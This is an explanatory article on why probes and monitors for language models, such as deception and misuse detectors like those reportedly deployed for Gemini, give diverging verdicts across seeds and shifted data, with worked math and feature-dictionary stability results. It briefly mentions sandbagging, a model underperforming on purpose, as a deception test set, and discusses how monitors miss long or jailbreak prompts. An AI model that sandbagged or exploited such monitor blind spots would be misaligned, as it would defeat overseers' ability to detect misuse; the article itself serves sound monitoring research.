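# Seed ensembles, disagreement tests and diversify-then-select training for probes and monitors

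## Why can two equally accurate probes give opposite answers on a new input?

Researchers train small tools to read or monitor AI models. Several versions of such a tool can score equally well on data like their training data and still give different answers on other kinds of data. Standard testing does not reveal the difference, because the test data resemble the training data. Seed ensembles, disagreement tests and diversify-then-select training are methods from general machine learning for dealing with this problem. The tools discussed here are mostly probes for large language models.

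### The tools and their vocabulary

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and detects some property of the text, such as deception or a request for help with a crime. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has a weight vector w. It scores an activation x by the dot product w·x and flags the input when the score passes a threshold.

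A monitor is any system that checks a model's inputs, outputs or activations and flags possible problems. A probe can serve as a monitor and needs little extra compute, because the model already computes the activations. Google DeepMind uses probes to catch misuse in the public versions of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this deployment and studies probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

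A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is another tool for the same activations. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and each entry in that dictionary is a feature. (The worked example below uses "feature" in its looser sense, for any property that an activation encodes.)

Training any of these tools usually involves random choices of initial weights and the order of training examples. A number called the seed fixes those choices, so training can be fully repeatable. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), a rerun of 864 probes reproduced all 7,776 accuracy figures exactly. Changing the seed can produce a different tool from the same training procedure, which is why the Gemini team trains each probe with 100 seeds before picking one. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can likewise end up with different dictionaries.

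The usual score for a detector is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. A detector that scores below 0.5 ranks most positive-negative pairs the wrong way round.

The source distribution is the kind of data that developers have labels for and train on. The target distribution is the kind that the tool is used on, for which there are few or no labels. The two can be very different. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts. In the test set, the plain linear probe then missed 13.7% of the short attack prompts and 99.1% of the long ones, where the harmful request was beside or inside large amounts of ordinary code.

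### Two perfect probes and one new input

In a toy example, activations have two coordinates. The first encodes the intended feature, whether a speaker in the text is lying, as +1 for a lie and −1 for honesty. The second encodes a spurious feature, meaning one that correlates with the intended feature in the training data but has no necessary connection to it. Here the spurious feature is whether the text is role-play, with +3 for role-play and −3 otherwise. The training set has two examples: a lie in role-play at (1, 3), labelled positive, and an honest text outside role-play at (−1, −3), labelled negative.

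The probe (1, 0) depends only on the first coordinate, and the probe (0, 1) depends only on the second. The first scores the training points at +1 and −1 and the second scores them at +3 and −3, so both separate the two classes perfectly with a threshold of zero. Each has an AUROC of 1, and would also have an AUROC of 1 on any amount of held-out data of the same kind.

The probes then receive a lie that is not role-play, the input (1, −3). The probe (1, 0) scores it at 1·1 + 0·(−3) = +1 and flags it, while the probe (0, 1) scores it at 0·1 + 1·(−3) = −3 and lets it through. The wrong score is three times as far from the threshold as the right one, so anyone who treats distance from the threshold as confidence will trust the wrong probe more. On a target set with (1, −3) as the positive and (−1, 3) as the negative, the first probe's AUROC would stay at 1 and the second's would fall to 0.

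These two probes are the extremes of a large family. Any probe (a, b) classifies both training points correctly if a + 3b > 0, and half of all directions in the plane meet that condition. The score on the new input is a − 3b, so the intended answer also needs a > 3b. Both conditions hold only when a > 3|b|, which is a wedge of about 37 degrees out of the 180 that fit the training data. Roughly four fifths of the probes that fit the training data therefore get the new input wrong. Real training recipes do not pick directions evenly, so this fraction does not predict how often a trained probe fails. It does illustrate how weakly two labelled points, or two million like them, constrain the probe.

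### Underspecification

The name for this condition, underspecification, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). D'Amour and colleagues use "pipeline" to mean the whole procedure for training and validating a predictor. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many different predictors that do equally well on test data from the training distribution. Developers tend to treat those predictors as interchangeable because they look only at test performance, which is the same for all of them.

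D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where good accuracy on the source data conflicts with good behaviour elsewhere. The two-coordinate example becomes a structural failure if the first coordinate is wrong in a tenth of the training cases while the second is always right. The probe (0, 1) is then more accurate than (1, 0) on the source data, so ordinary validation will select it whatever the seed. In the underspecified case, some probe behaves well everywhere without losing source accuracy, but nothing in the pipeline favours it. Retraining can reveal an underspecified choice, whereas a structural failure can look the same in every run.

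McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

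On held-out examples from MNLI, the training dataset, the copies' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a diagnostic set on which shallow word matching fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that treats shared words as proof of entailment will label this pair as entailment. On such swaps of subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% with a mean of 19%, where guessing would give 50%. On sentences like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", it ranged from 4% to 76%.

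Their explanation is that the training loss has many minima, all about equally low, and that the starting weights and the order of examples determine which one a run reaches. Later work gives this some support. Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the copies that handle syntax and the copies that match words lie in separate basins of the loss, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). Grouping the hundred copies by basin gives essentially the same two groups as grouping them by their HANS results.

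Although the 2019 results include wide ranges across seeds, all hundred copies scored between 0% and 4% on passives ("The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers"). They were almost always wrong together, so comparing seeds would not reveal the error.

D'Amour and colleagues later replicated the BERT result and found the same pattern in several other fields. In their main image experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. Accuracy was 75.9%, give or take 0.11 points, on ordinary ImageNet test images, but varied far more between copies on artificially corrupted versions of them. On average, two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test images and 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

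Part of that rise is expected, because models that make more errors have more chances to make different ones. But chance alone doesn't explain the spread in accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues used permutation tests, which reshuffle results to estimate how much variation chance would produce, and found more variation than that between seeds. The variation persisted in a family of image models pre-trained on far more data. They conclude that developers need some criterion beyond held-out accuracy for choosing among predictors.

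Both studies are old, and both concern whole networks. A linear probe trained with the usual penalty on large weights has a single loss minimum, so the explanation based on separate basins does not apply to it. But many different directions can still fit the training data. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), for example, ten toxicity probes, each fitted to a different subset of one dataset, had weight vectors with an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, where 1 would mean the same direction. That figure may overstate the practical difference, because two weight vectors can differ mostly along directions in which activations hardly vary, and the probes would then give much the same answers.

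*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on verdicts. The study trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer is correct, and scored them on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is as good as an oracle. On short answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on middle-layer activations and a small transformer on attention patterns both scored 0.63 when their training data matched the test data. When they were trained on a different task, they scored 0.35 and −0.27 respectively on the same test sets, the latter worse than chance. The two probes differ in design, so this comparison is looser than one between seeds, and each figure comes from a single seed. Still, the gap is more than three times the largest standard deviation measured across seeds in the study's checks (0.18), and nobody could have predicted it from the matching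 scores of 0.63.

### What more data can repair

Runs of the same recipe also get different test scores because a test set is a finite sample. Two predictors that are equally good over the whole distribution will still score slightly differently on it. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this sampling effect from real differences between runs. Across 1,000 fine-tunings of the smaller version of BERT on a paraphrase task, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 over the whole distribution. For the larger version the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so those runs did differ in quality.

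A larger test set reduces the sampling effect, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement between the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the input (1, −3). Once the weights are fixed, their scores on that input are always +1 and −3. A larger training set doesn't help either if every new point has the form (k, 3k), labelled positive for k above zero and negative for k below. Each of these points imposes the same condition, a + 3b > 0, so adding a million of them leaves the set of perfect probes unchanged. Adding the single point (1, −3) with a positive label would narrow the set, because it imposes the new condition a > 3b, which rules out the probe (0, 1).

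In practice, a large dataset will usually include a few lies outside role-play, and then more data does help, though slowly. If such cases make up one in a thousand examples, the right probe and the wrong one differ by only 0.1 percentage points in held-out accuracy, which sampling noise can easily hide.

A probe may also fail on new data because the activations do not contain the information it needs, in which case choosing a different candidate would not help. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activations from role-played scenarios and tested them on three other deception datasets, where AUROCs ranged from 0.606 to 0.874. Probes trained with labels from the target datasets, on a compressed version of the same activations, reached 0.869 to 0.950. The activations therefore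 contained the information, but the probes trained on role-played scenarios used directions that did not transfer well to the other datasets.

Yoo and Skapars then restricted the probe to between 8 and 15 principal components (directions along which the source activations vary a great deal), which they chose using target labels. They still fitted the weights on role-play data alone. AUROC rose by 0.23 on the dataset about sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. Because the choice of components used target labels, this result shows that a transferable probe exists but not how to find one without such labels. It would count as underspecification in the strict sense only if the restricted probe also matched the ordinary one on the source data, which AUROCs on the target data cannot establish.

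The problem is harder when the relation between activations and correctness changes from one dataset to the next. Stacey and colleagues found that this appeared to happen, especially for long answers. Linear probes still did well when trained and tested within one dataset, so the activations still contained information about correctness. If the direction that works on the target data is wrong on the source data, training more probes to fit the source will not find it.

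If at least one of the probes that fit is good, developers can respond in three ways. They can train a seed ensemble, which is several versions of one tool trained the same way with different seeds, and report how much the versions vary. They can compare the versions' outputs on each new input and treat a wide spread as a warning that the verdict on that input is unreliable. Or they can deliberately train candidates that differ, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and choose among them using a small labelled set from the target distribution.

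## How much does a probe change when it is retrained?

Retraining a probe many times takes little compute because the language model only has to run once. Kramár and colleagues save its activations to disk and train every probe from the saved copy. How much the resulting probes differ depends on what the developer changes between runs, and for one common kind of probe, changing the seed has no effect.

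### What can differ between runs

Changing only the seed varies the initial weights and the data order, so the spread across seeds measures how much a probe depends on chance during optimisation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) averaged the predictions of language models trained with different seeds, and found that varying only the initial weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit of varying both. Some probes have no data order to vary, because each training step uses the whole training set. Kramár and colleagues train their probes this way, so their seeds mainly change the initial weights.

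A developer can also resample the training examples, usually with the bootstrap, which draws a new training set of the same size from the old one with replacement, so some examples repeat and others are left out. Comparing probes trained on these resamples shows how much the result depends on which examples the developer happened to collect. The dependence is strong when labels are scarce. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether an answer is correct, using activations from Qwen2-7B compressed to eight dimensions. Over repeated runs, AUROC was 0.636 ± 0.042 with 10 labelled examples and 0.894 ± 0.010 with 400.

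Many probes are trained on contrast prompts, pairs of prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as an instruction to answer honestly and an instruction to lie. Rewording the prompts changes the activations, so the spread across probes trained on different wordings measures how much a probe depends on the developer's wording. The choice of prompt can be the largest source of variation. In one study of deception probes, it explained 70.6% of the variance in results.

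Changing a probe's layer or architecture (the form of the classifier and how it combines scores from many tokens) creates a different design. The spread in results across designs helps show whether a finding holds for more than one of them, but it doesn't estimate how much the probe a company uses would change if it were retrained.

A probe's results can also change without retraining. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* keeps each probe's weights fixed and varies the language model's batch size and numerical precision. A seed ensemble does not measure this variation, because all its members normally receive the same activations.

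### Why a new seed may change nothing

A common linear probe is logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. Training looks for the weight vector w that minimises

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where yᵢ is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum over examples is convex, so it has no separate valleys, and the penalty curves upwards in every direction. Together they have exactly one lowest point. Training that converges reaches this point from any initial weights and with any order of examples.

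In the two-coordinate example, the lie in role-play at (1, 3) has y = +1 and the honest text at (−1, −3) has y = −1, so y·x is (1, 3) for both. Setting the gradient of L to zero gives

(a, b) = (2/λ) · σ(−(a + 3b)) · (1, 3)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The right-hand side is always a positive multiple of (1, 3), so the probe always lands along that direction. With λ = 0.1 it is about 0.39·(1, 3). The role-play coordinate gets three times the weight of the lying coordinate simply because its values are three times as large. On the input (1, −3), the lie outside role-play, the score is 0.39·(1 − 9), or about −3.1, and the probe lets the lie through. A hundred seeds would give a hundred copies of this probe, with no spread and the same error.

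This holds only if training converges. Without the penalty, each step of plain gradient descent in this example moves the weights only along (1, 3). A probe that starts at (0.3, −0.1) and has moved by t·(1, 3) scores the new input at 0.6 − 8t. It flags the lie until t reaches 0.075 and misses it afterwards, so stopping early preserves the seed's influence. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in image classifiers, where the effect of the initial weights on performance depends on how much of their influence survives training.

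A weak penalty and a short run can also preserve the influence of the starting weights. Kramár and colleagues train for 1,000 steps with AdamW, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay (AdamW's version of the penalty) of 0.003. In the usual implementation, that much decay removes only about 0.03% of a starting weight over the whole run. Their linear probe may well have stopped short of its optimum. Its median AUROC on a group of public datasets was 0.814, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression in earlier work. They attribute the gap to training settings that they had tuned for much larger probes.

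A logistic-regression probe may therefore depend on its seed or may not. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* trains its logistic-regression probes on batches of 256 examples and stops once the validation loss has not improved for 10 passes through the data. A developer can check whether the seed matters by refitting the probe with a few seeds and comparing the scores.

If every seed gives the same probe, the developer has to vary the data instead. Suppose that 1,000 training examples include one lie outside role-play and otherwise follow the old pattern. A bootstrap resample omits that example about 37% of the time, because 0.999 to the power 1,000 is about 0.37. A probe trained on such a resample points along (1, 3) as before and misses lies outside role-play. The other 63% of resamples include the example, and with a weak enough penalty the probe's direction moves towards (1, 0) and it flags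 those lies. The resampled probes then disagree about lies outside role-play, while probes that differ only in seed would all agree. If the training set contained no such lie, resampling could not help, but a contrast prompt that asks for a lie outside role-play could supply one.

Probes with a hidden layer do not have a guaranteed single optimum, so a new seed can change them even when training converges.

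### One hundred seeds per architecture

The Gemini study measured the effect of the seed in a realistic monitor. From the 100 seeds of each architecture, Kramár and colleagues kept the probe with the lowest loss on a validation set and measured its loss on a separate test set. This loss is a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. A test loss of 0.03 therefore means a weighted error rate of 3%. (The study also tests a cascade that passes uncertain inputs to a language model, but the figures here are for probes alone.)

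Kramár and colleagues compared the seed chosen by validation loss with the median seed, the one whose validation loss was in the middle of the hundred. The chosen seed's test loss was lower by an average of 0.008 across architectures, with a median reduction of 0.003. The choice of architecture made a larger difference. The median seed of the mean-pooled linear probe, which averages its score over all tokens, had a test loss of 0.064. The median seed of the best architecture had a test loss of 0.025 according to the main text, although the lowest such loss in the detailed results is 0.027.

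The effect of the seed was very uneven, as these test losses for five of the architectures show:

| Probe | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention (highest weighted average within a ten-token window) | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Attention (weighted average over all tokens) | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| MultiMax (highest-scoring tokens only) | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.029 |
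| Linear, mean over all tokens | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |

Two of the ten architectures in the detailed results, both of which take the highest-scoring tokens, account for about 70% of the total gain from selection. This is why the average cut is much larger than the median. Selection slightly increased the test loss for the linear probe with a moving average.

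The two linear probes are trained the same way and differ only in how they combine token scores when in use. The best of 100 seeds is barely better than the median seed with a plain mean, but has little more than half the median seed's loss with a moving average. Since the loss varies between seeds, their weights must differ. These differences probably average out over a whole prompt but affect the score of its highest-scoring stretch.

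The seed with the lowest test loss often did much better than the one chosen on validation data. The best attention probe had a test loss of 0.018, about half the loss of the chosen attention probe and lower than the chosen seed's loss for any architecture. Part of this gap is luck, because the lowest of 100 noisy measurements tends to fall below its true value. Much of the rest may be due to the validation data, which contained only short harmless and harmful prompts, while the test data also included long prompts, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might bring the chosen seed closer to the best one.

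They advise developers to put architecture search ahead of seed tuning, since the gap between architectures is over 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed. However, they identified the best architecture by test loss and chose seeds by validation loss, so the two figures are not quite comparable. If seeds could also be chosen by test loss, the average gain over the ten architectures would be 0.021, and the gap between architectures would be less than twice that. Nobody can choose a deployed probe by test loss, so the advice is sound for a team with validation data like theirs. A team whose validation data is closer to real use might gain much more from choosing among seeds.

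### Comparing procedures instead of single probes

The result of comparing two trained probes can depend on their seeds. Kramár and colleagues therefore compare whole procedures, asking how often method A would beat method B if a team trained 100 seeds of each, kept the best of each on validation data, and compared their test losses.

Repeating all that training many times would take a lot of compute, so the comparison uses a bootstrap over the existing probes. Each of the 100 seeds has a validation loss and a test loss. One round draws 100 seeds with replacement, finds the drawn seed with the lowest validation loss and records its test loss. Many rounds give a distribution of test losses for each method, and comparing the distributions shows how often method A beats method B.

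The rolling attention probe beat both linear probes in every resample and the attention probe in more than 99.6% of them. The best attention seed had a lower test loss than the best rolling attention seed (0.018 against 0.022), but selection by validation loss rarely picks that attention seed, so the rolling attention procedure still does better. The rolling attention probe beat the architecture AlphaEvolve found by automated search 51% of the time, which is no evidence of a difference.

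This kind of bootstrap relies on very few probes. The seed with the lowest validation loss appears in a resample with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and is selected whenever it appears. One of the best three seeds is selected in 95% of resamples. Kramár and colleagues recognise the problem and use a smoothed version for their error bars. They fit a smooth density to the pairs of validation and test losses, draw 100 synthetic pairs from it, and record the test loss of the pair with the lowest validation loss. They repeat the draw 20,000 times and use the middle 95% of the recorded test losses as the error bar.

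Both versions measure only the effect of changing the seed. The training prompts, layer and test prompts stay the same, so a frequency of 100% does not mean that the ranking would hold with a new training set or test set.

### Spread on familiar and unfamiliar data

The choice of seed matters less when the test data resemble the training data, as they do in the public datasets. On those datasets, Kramár and colleagues found that the seed that did best on the test set, out of 100, scored only 0.011 AUROC higher than the median seed on average.

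Cho and colleagues also report small spreads on familiar data. They trained probes for answer correctness on 11 language models, mainly using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of AUROC was below 0.02 for ten of the models. The standard deviation rose to about 0.20 in some tests where probes for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on one dataset and tested on another. With three runs, this means the highest and lowest AUROC differed by roughly 0.35 or more.

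These seeds determined how questions were split into training and test sets and assigned to cross-validation folds, as well as the random sampling for a rival method. The probe is L2-penalised logistic regression, so its initial weights should have no effect once it converges. The spread therefore comes from refitting the probe on different questions and, within a dataset, from testing it on different ones. Unlike the Gemini sweep, it does not measure randomness in optimisation.

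The spread also does not always grow on unfamiliar data. In the detailed results for six other models, the largest standard deviation was 0.038 within a dataset and 0.031 between datasets. For Llama-3.2-1B, a probe trained on TruthfulQA ranked most pairs of correct and made-up answers in HaluEval the wrong way round, and did so almost equally often each time it was retrained (AUROC 0.181, standard deviation 0.001).

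### Training spread and sampling error

The spread across training runs is separate from the sampling error of a finite test set. For an accuracy p on n test items, sampling gives a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n).

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tests probes for syntax. On the base version of Gemma-4 E4B, three seeds gave accuracies of 60.4%, 47.9% and 62.5%. Every accuracy in the paper's seed comparison is a multiple of 1/48, which suggests a test set of 48 items. If so, the standard error at this level of accuracy is about 7 percentage points, similar to the reported standard deviation of 6.4 points across seeds. On Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, all three seeds scored exactly 62.5%. That score would also have a standard error of about 7 points, so the agreement between seeds does not make it precise.

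Training more seeds does not shrink the standard error, because every seed is tested on the same items. Two probes with the same true accuracy that give different verdicts on a fraction d of inputs will typically differ in measured accuracy by about √(d/n), where n is the number of test items. With d at 10% and 1,000 items, that is one percentage point. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* points out that a difference in accuracy gives only a lower bound on the number of verdicts that changed.

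Kramár and colleagues calculate error bars differently for probes and for the language models they compare them with. The probes' error bars cover variation between seeds but not the uncertainty from the limited size of the test set. The language models' error bars cover only the test set, because these models need no training here and give fixed answers. A reader who compares the two directly will therefore miss part of the uncertainty in the probes' results.

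Training spread can be the larger of the two. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek three times with different seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, while they put the sampling error for a benchmark of that size at ±3.4 points. Every improvement that they had previously credited to better data or a better recipe was smaller than the gap between their best and worst seeds. These were whole language models rather than probes, but their formula for the number of seeds applies to both:

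n ≈ 2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · s / Δ)²

Here s is the standard deviation across seeds, Δ is the true difference between two methods, and n is the number of runs each method needs for a 90% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 runs of each method to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. *Encoded but Not Decoded* reports an average accuracy on Gemma-4 E4B of 56.9% for the base model and 66.0% for the instruction-tuned one. Confirming a difference of that size would take about 13 seeds for each model, but the study used three.

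### What to report about a retrained probe

A report on a probe should give the number of runs, because a few runs give a poor estimate of spread. If results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate after three runs, and 0.88 to 1.16 times the estimate after 100. Training a probe takes little compute, so there is seldom a good reason to stop at three runs.

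The report should also list what differed between the runs. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) does this for every experiment. In its three-seed replication, the same seed sets both the train-test split and the initial weights, so the spread combines the effects of both. Its headline experiment doesn't set a seed for the initial weights, which makes it harder to repeat exactly. Without such a list, a reader could easily assume that the spread in Cho and colleagues' results measures the same thing as the spread in the Gemini study.

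Evaluations should report the spread between retrained probes separately for data like the training data and for shifted data. A single average could combine a standard deviation below 0.02 with one of 0.20 and hide the tests in which retraining matters most. Evaluations should also report the average score on each kind of data, since the TruthfulQA probe for Llama-3.2-1B had almost no spread on HaluEval but an AUROC of 0.181, well below chance.

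Readers also need to know how the final run was chosen and on which data. With normally distributed scores, the best of 100 runs lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of three about 0.85. If the best of 100 runs is scored on the same data used to choose it, that score is therefore not comparable with a rival's single run. Automated search adds to the problem. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 probe architectures using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the highest-scoring ones. They believe a large early improvement came from lucky seeds, and they reduced the noise by running several seeds in each evaluation.

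Finally, the report should give the median run as well as the chosen one. A company will deploy the chosen run, but the median is a better guide to what another team will get from training the same probe once. For the Gemini rolling attention probe, the report would list 100 runs with different initial weights and the same training prompts, selection by weighted error on short validation prompts, and test losses of 0.026 for the chosen run and 0.027 for the median. For the MultiMax probe, the two losses would be 0.054 and 0.076, so a team that trained it once should expect a considerably higher loss than the published one.

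## How much of a feature dictionary survives a change of seed?

A developer chooses the property a probe should detect, but training determines which directions enter an SAE's dictionary, so a new seed can change which features it contains. When researchers retrain SAEs on the same activations with different seeds, some features return in almost every run and others in almost none.

### How to compare two dictionaries

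An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation h it computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z holds one number for each feature, and most are zero. Column i of W_dec is the direction of feature i. Row i of W_enc, with its bias, determines when the feature activates and how strongly. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between h and its reconstruction ĥ.

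The variants differ mainly in how they keep z sparse. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the rest, while a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest values. Neither loss is convex, so different initial weights can lead to different minima, unlike in penalised logistic regression.

Two runs may learn the same features in a different order, so researchers have to match features before comparing the dictionaries. One-to-one assignment pairs every feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairs that maximise average cosine similarity. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, even if several features share a neighbour. Under either rule, researchers usually count a pair as a match if its cosine similarity is at least 0.7.

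Nearest-neighbour matching and one-to-one assignment can give different answers. Suppose one dictionary has features at 0° and 20° in a plane, and the other has features at 10° and 90°. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, both features in the first dictionary match the one at 10°, with a cosine of 0.98. One-to-one assignment pairs 0° with 10°, which leaves 20° paired with 90° at a cosine of only 0.34. The share of the first dictionary's features that recur is therefore 100% under the nearest-neighbour rule and 50% under one-to-one assignment.

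This conflict is rare in real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found essentially the same share of matches with either rule. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two sets of matched features overlapped by 97.8%.

The threshold of 0.7 matters more. It rules out coincidence, since the best of 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space would typically reach a cosine of only about 0.14. But two features with a cosine of 0.7 are still about 46° apart, and only 49% of one's squared length lies along the other, so they may activate on noticeably different inputs.

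### How many features two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the initial weights. Under their strict definition, a feature was shared only if one-to-one matching gave it the same counterpart using encoder vectors as using decoder vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Two runs shared only 30% of their features for SAEs with 131,000 features on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

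They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would have no match in any of the eight. Features must therefore differ greatly in how reliably they reappear across runs, which the average match rate does not show.

Many of the unmatched features have a clear meaning. One activates on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given only this description predicted where the feature activates with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature's assigned counterpart in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would probably have missed the court-citation feature.

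The fraction of features shared across seeds fell as Paulo and Belrose made the dictionary larger or let more features activate at once, and it rose with longer training.

### The reappearance probability

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how reliably each feature reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features and k = 64, and was trained on a billion tokens. Only the initial weights differed between runs.

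They take one run as the anchor. For feature i of the anchor, they count how many of the other N = 95 dictionaries contain a feature whose decoder vector has a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. If that count is Xᵢ, the estimated reappearance probability is

p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ/N

The mean p̂ over all features was about 0.75. Most values lay towards the two ends, with many features in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if p̂ is at least 0.95, meaning a match in at least 91 of the 95 runs, and unstable if p̂ is at most 0.05, meaning a match in at most four. In their comparison of SAE variants, this recipe gave 52% stable features, 10% unstable and 38% in between. A separate set of results for the same layer and dictionary size gives 45% stable and 8% unstable, so these shares are accurate only to within several points.

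Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but that share levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. A control experiment trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable share collapsed, but automatically generated descriptions of the features could still score well. A convincing description is therefore poor evidence that a feature will reappear in another run.

### How many runs a claim about one feature needs

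If the comparison runs have independent seeds, Xᵢ follows a binomial distribution and the standard error of p̂ᵢ is √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N). The table gives this error for a feature with a true reappearance probability of 0.75. It also gives the 95% lower confidence bound on pᵢ for a feature matched in every run.

| Comparison runs | Standard error at p = 0.75 | Lower limit after a match in every run |
|---|---|---|
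| 1 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| 95 | 0.04 | 0.97 |

With one comparison run, p̂ can only be 0 or 1, and a match is compatible with almost any true probability. Ten matches out of ten make it likely that the feature returns in at least three runs out of four. To show with 95% confidence that a feature returns at least 95% of the time, a developer needs matches in all of 59 comparison runs, because 0.95 to the power 59 is just under 0.05.

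Choosing a feature because it matched makes the problem worse. If each of 16,384 features had a 50% chance of reappearing in any given run, about 16 would match in all ten of ten runs by luck. Claims about a whole dictionary need far fewer runs than claims about a single feature, since they average over thousands of features.

Training dozens of large SAEs takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict stability from a single run. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses six statistics from one run to predict whether a feature is stable, with an AUROC of 0.869. A classifier fitted to one run's dictionary worked almost equally well on another's. However, the labels in the main experiment are noisy because they come from only two comparison runs. A developer could use such a classifier to discard doubtful features early, but would still have to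 retrain the SAE to confirm that the feature they care about is stable.

### Why 30% and 0.75 are not comparable

The figures from Llama and GPT-2 look like a contradiction, or like progress between 2025 and 2026. They are neither.

Averaging p̂ over the anchor features gives the same number as finding the share of anchor features with a match in each comparison run and averaging those shares. The mean p̂ of 0.75 therefore also means that, on average, 75% of the anchor features have a match in a given comparison run.

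Paulo and Belrose count a match only when both encoder and decoder agree, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoders, so some of the latter's matches would fail the stricter test. The SAEs also differ in almost every respect. The 0.75 figure is for GPT-2's residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. The 30% figure is for a feedforward layer in an 8-billion-parameter model, with a dictionary eight times as large. In Paulo and Belrose's tests, increasing the dictionary size alone lowered the overlap. None of these published experiments moves from one setting to the other by changing one factor at a time, so it is unknown how much of the gap each factor explains.

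The 30% is also not comparable to the 52% of stable features, because a feature that appears in half of all runs contributes to a pairwise share but does not count as stable.

### ReLU against TopK

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs share more features across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues give figures for this on GPT-2.

| SAE variant | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
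|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

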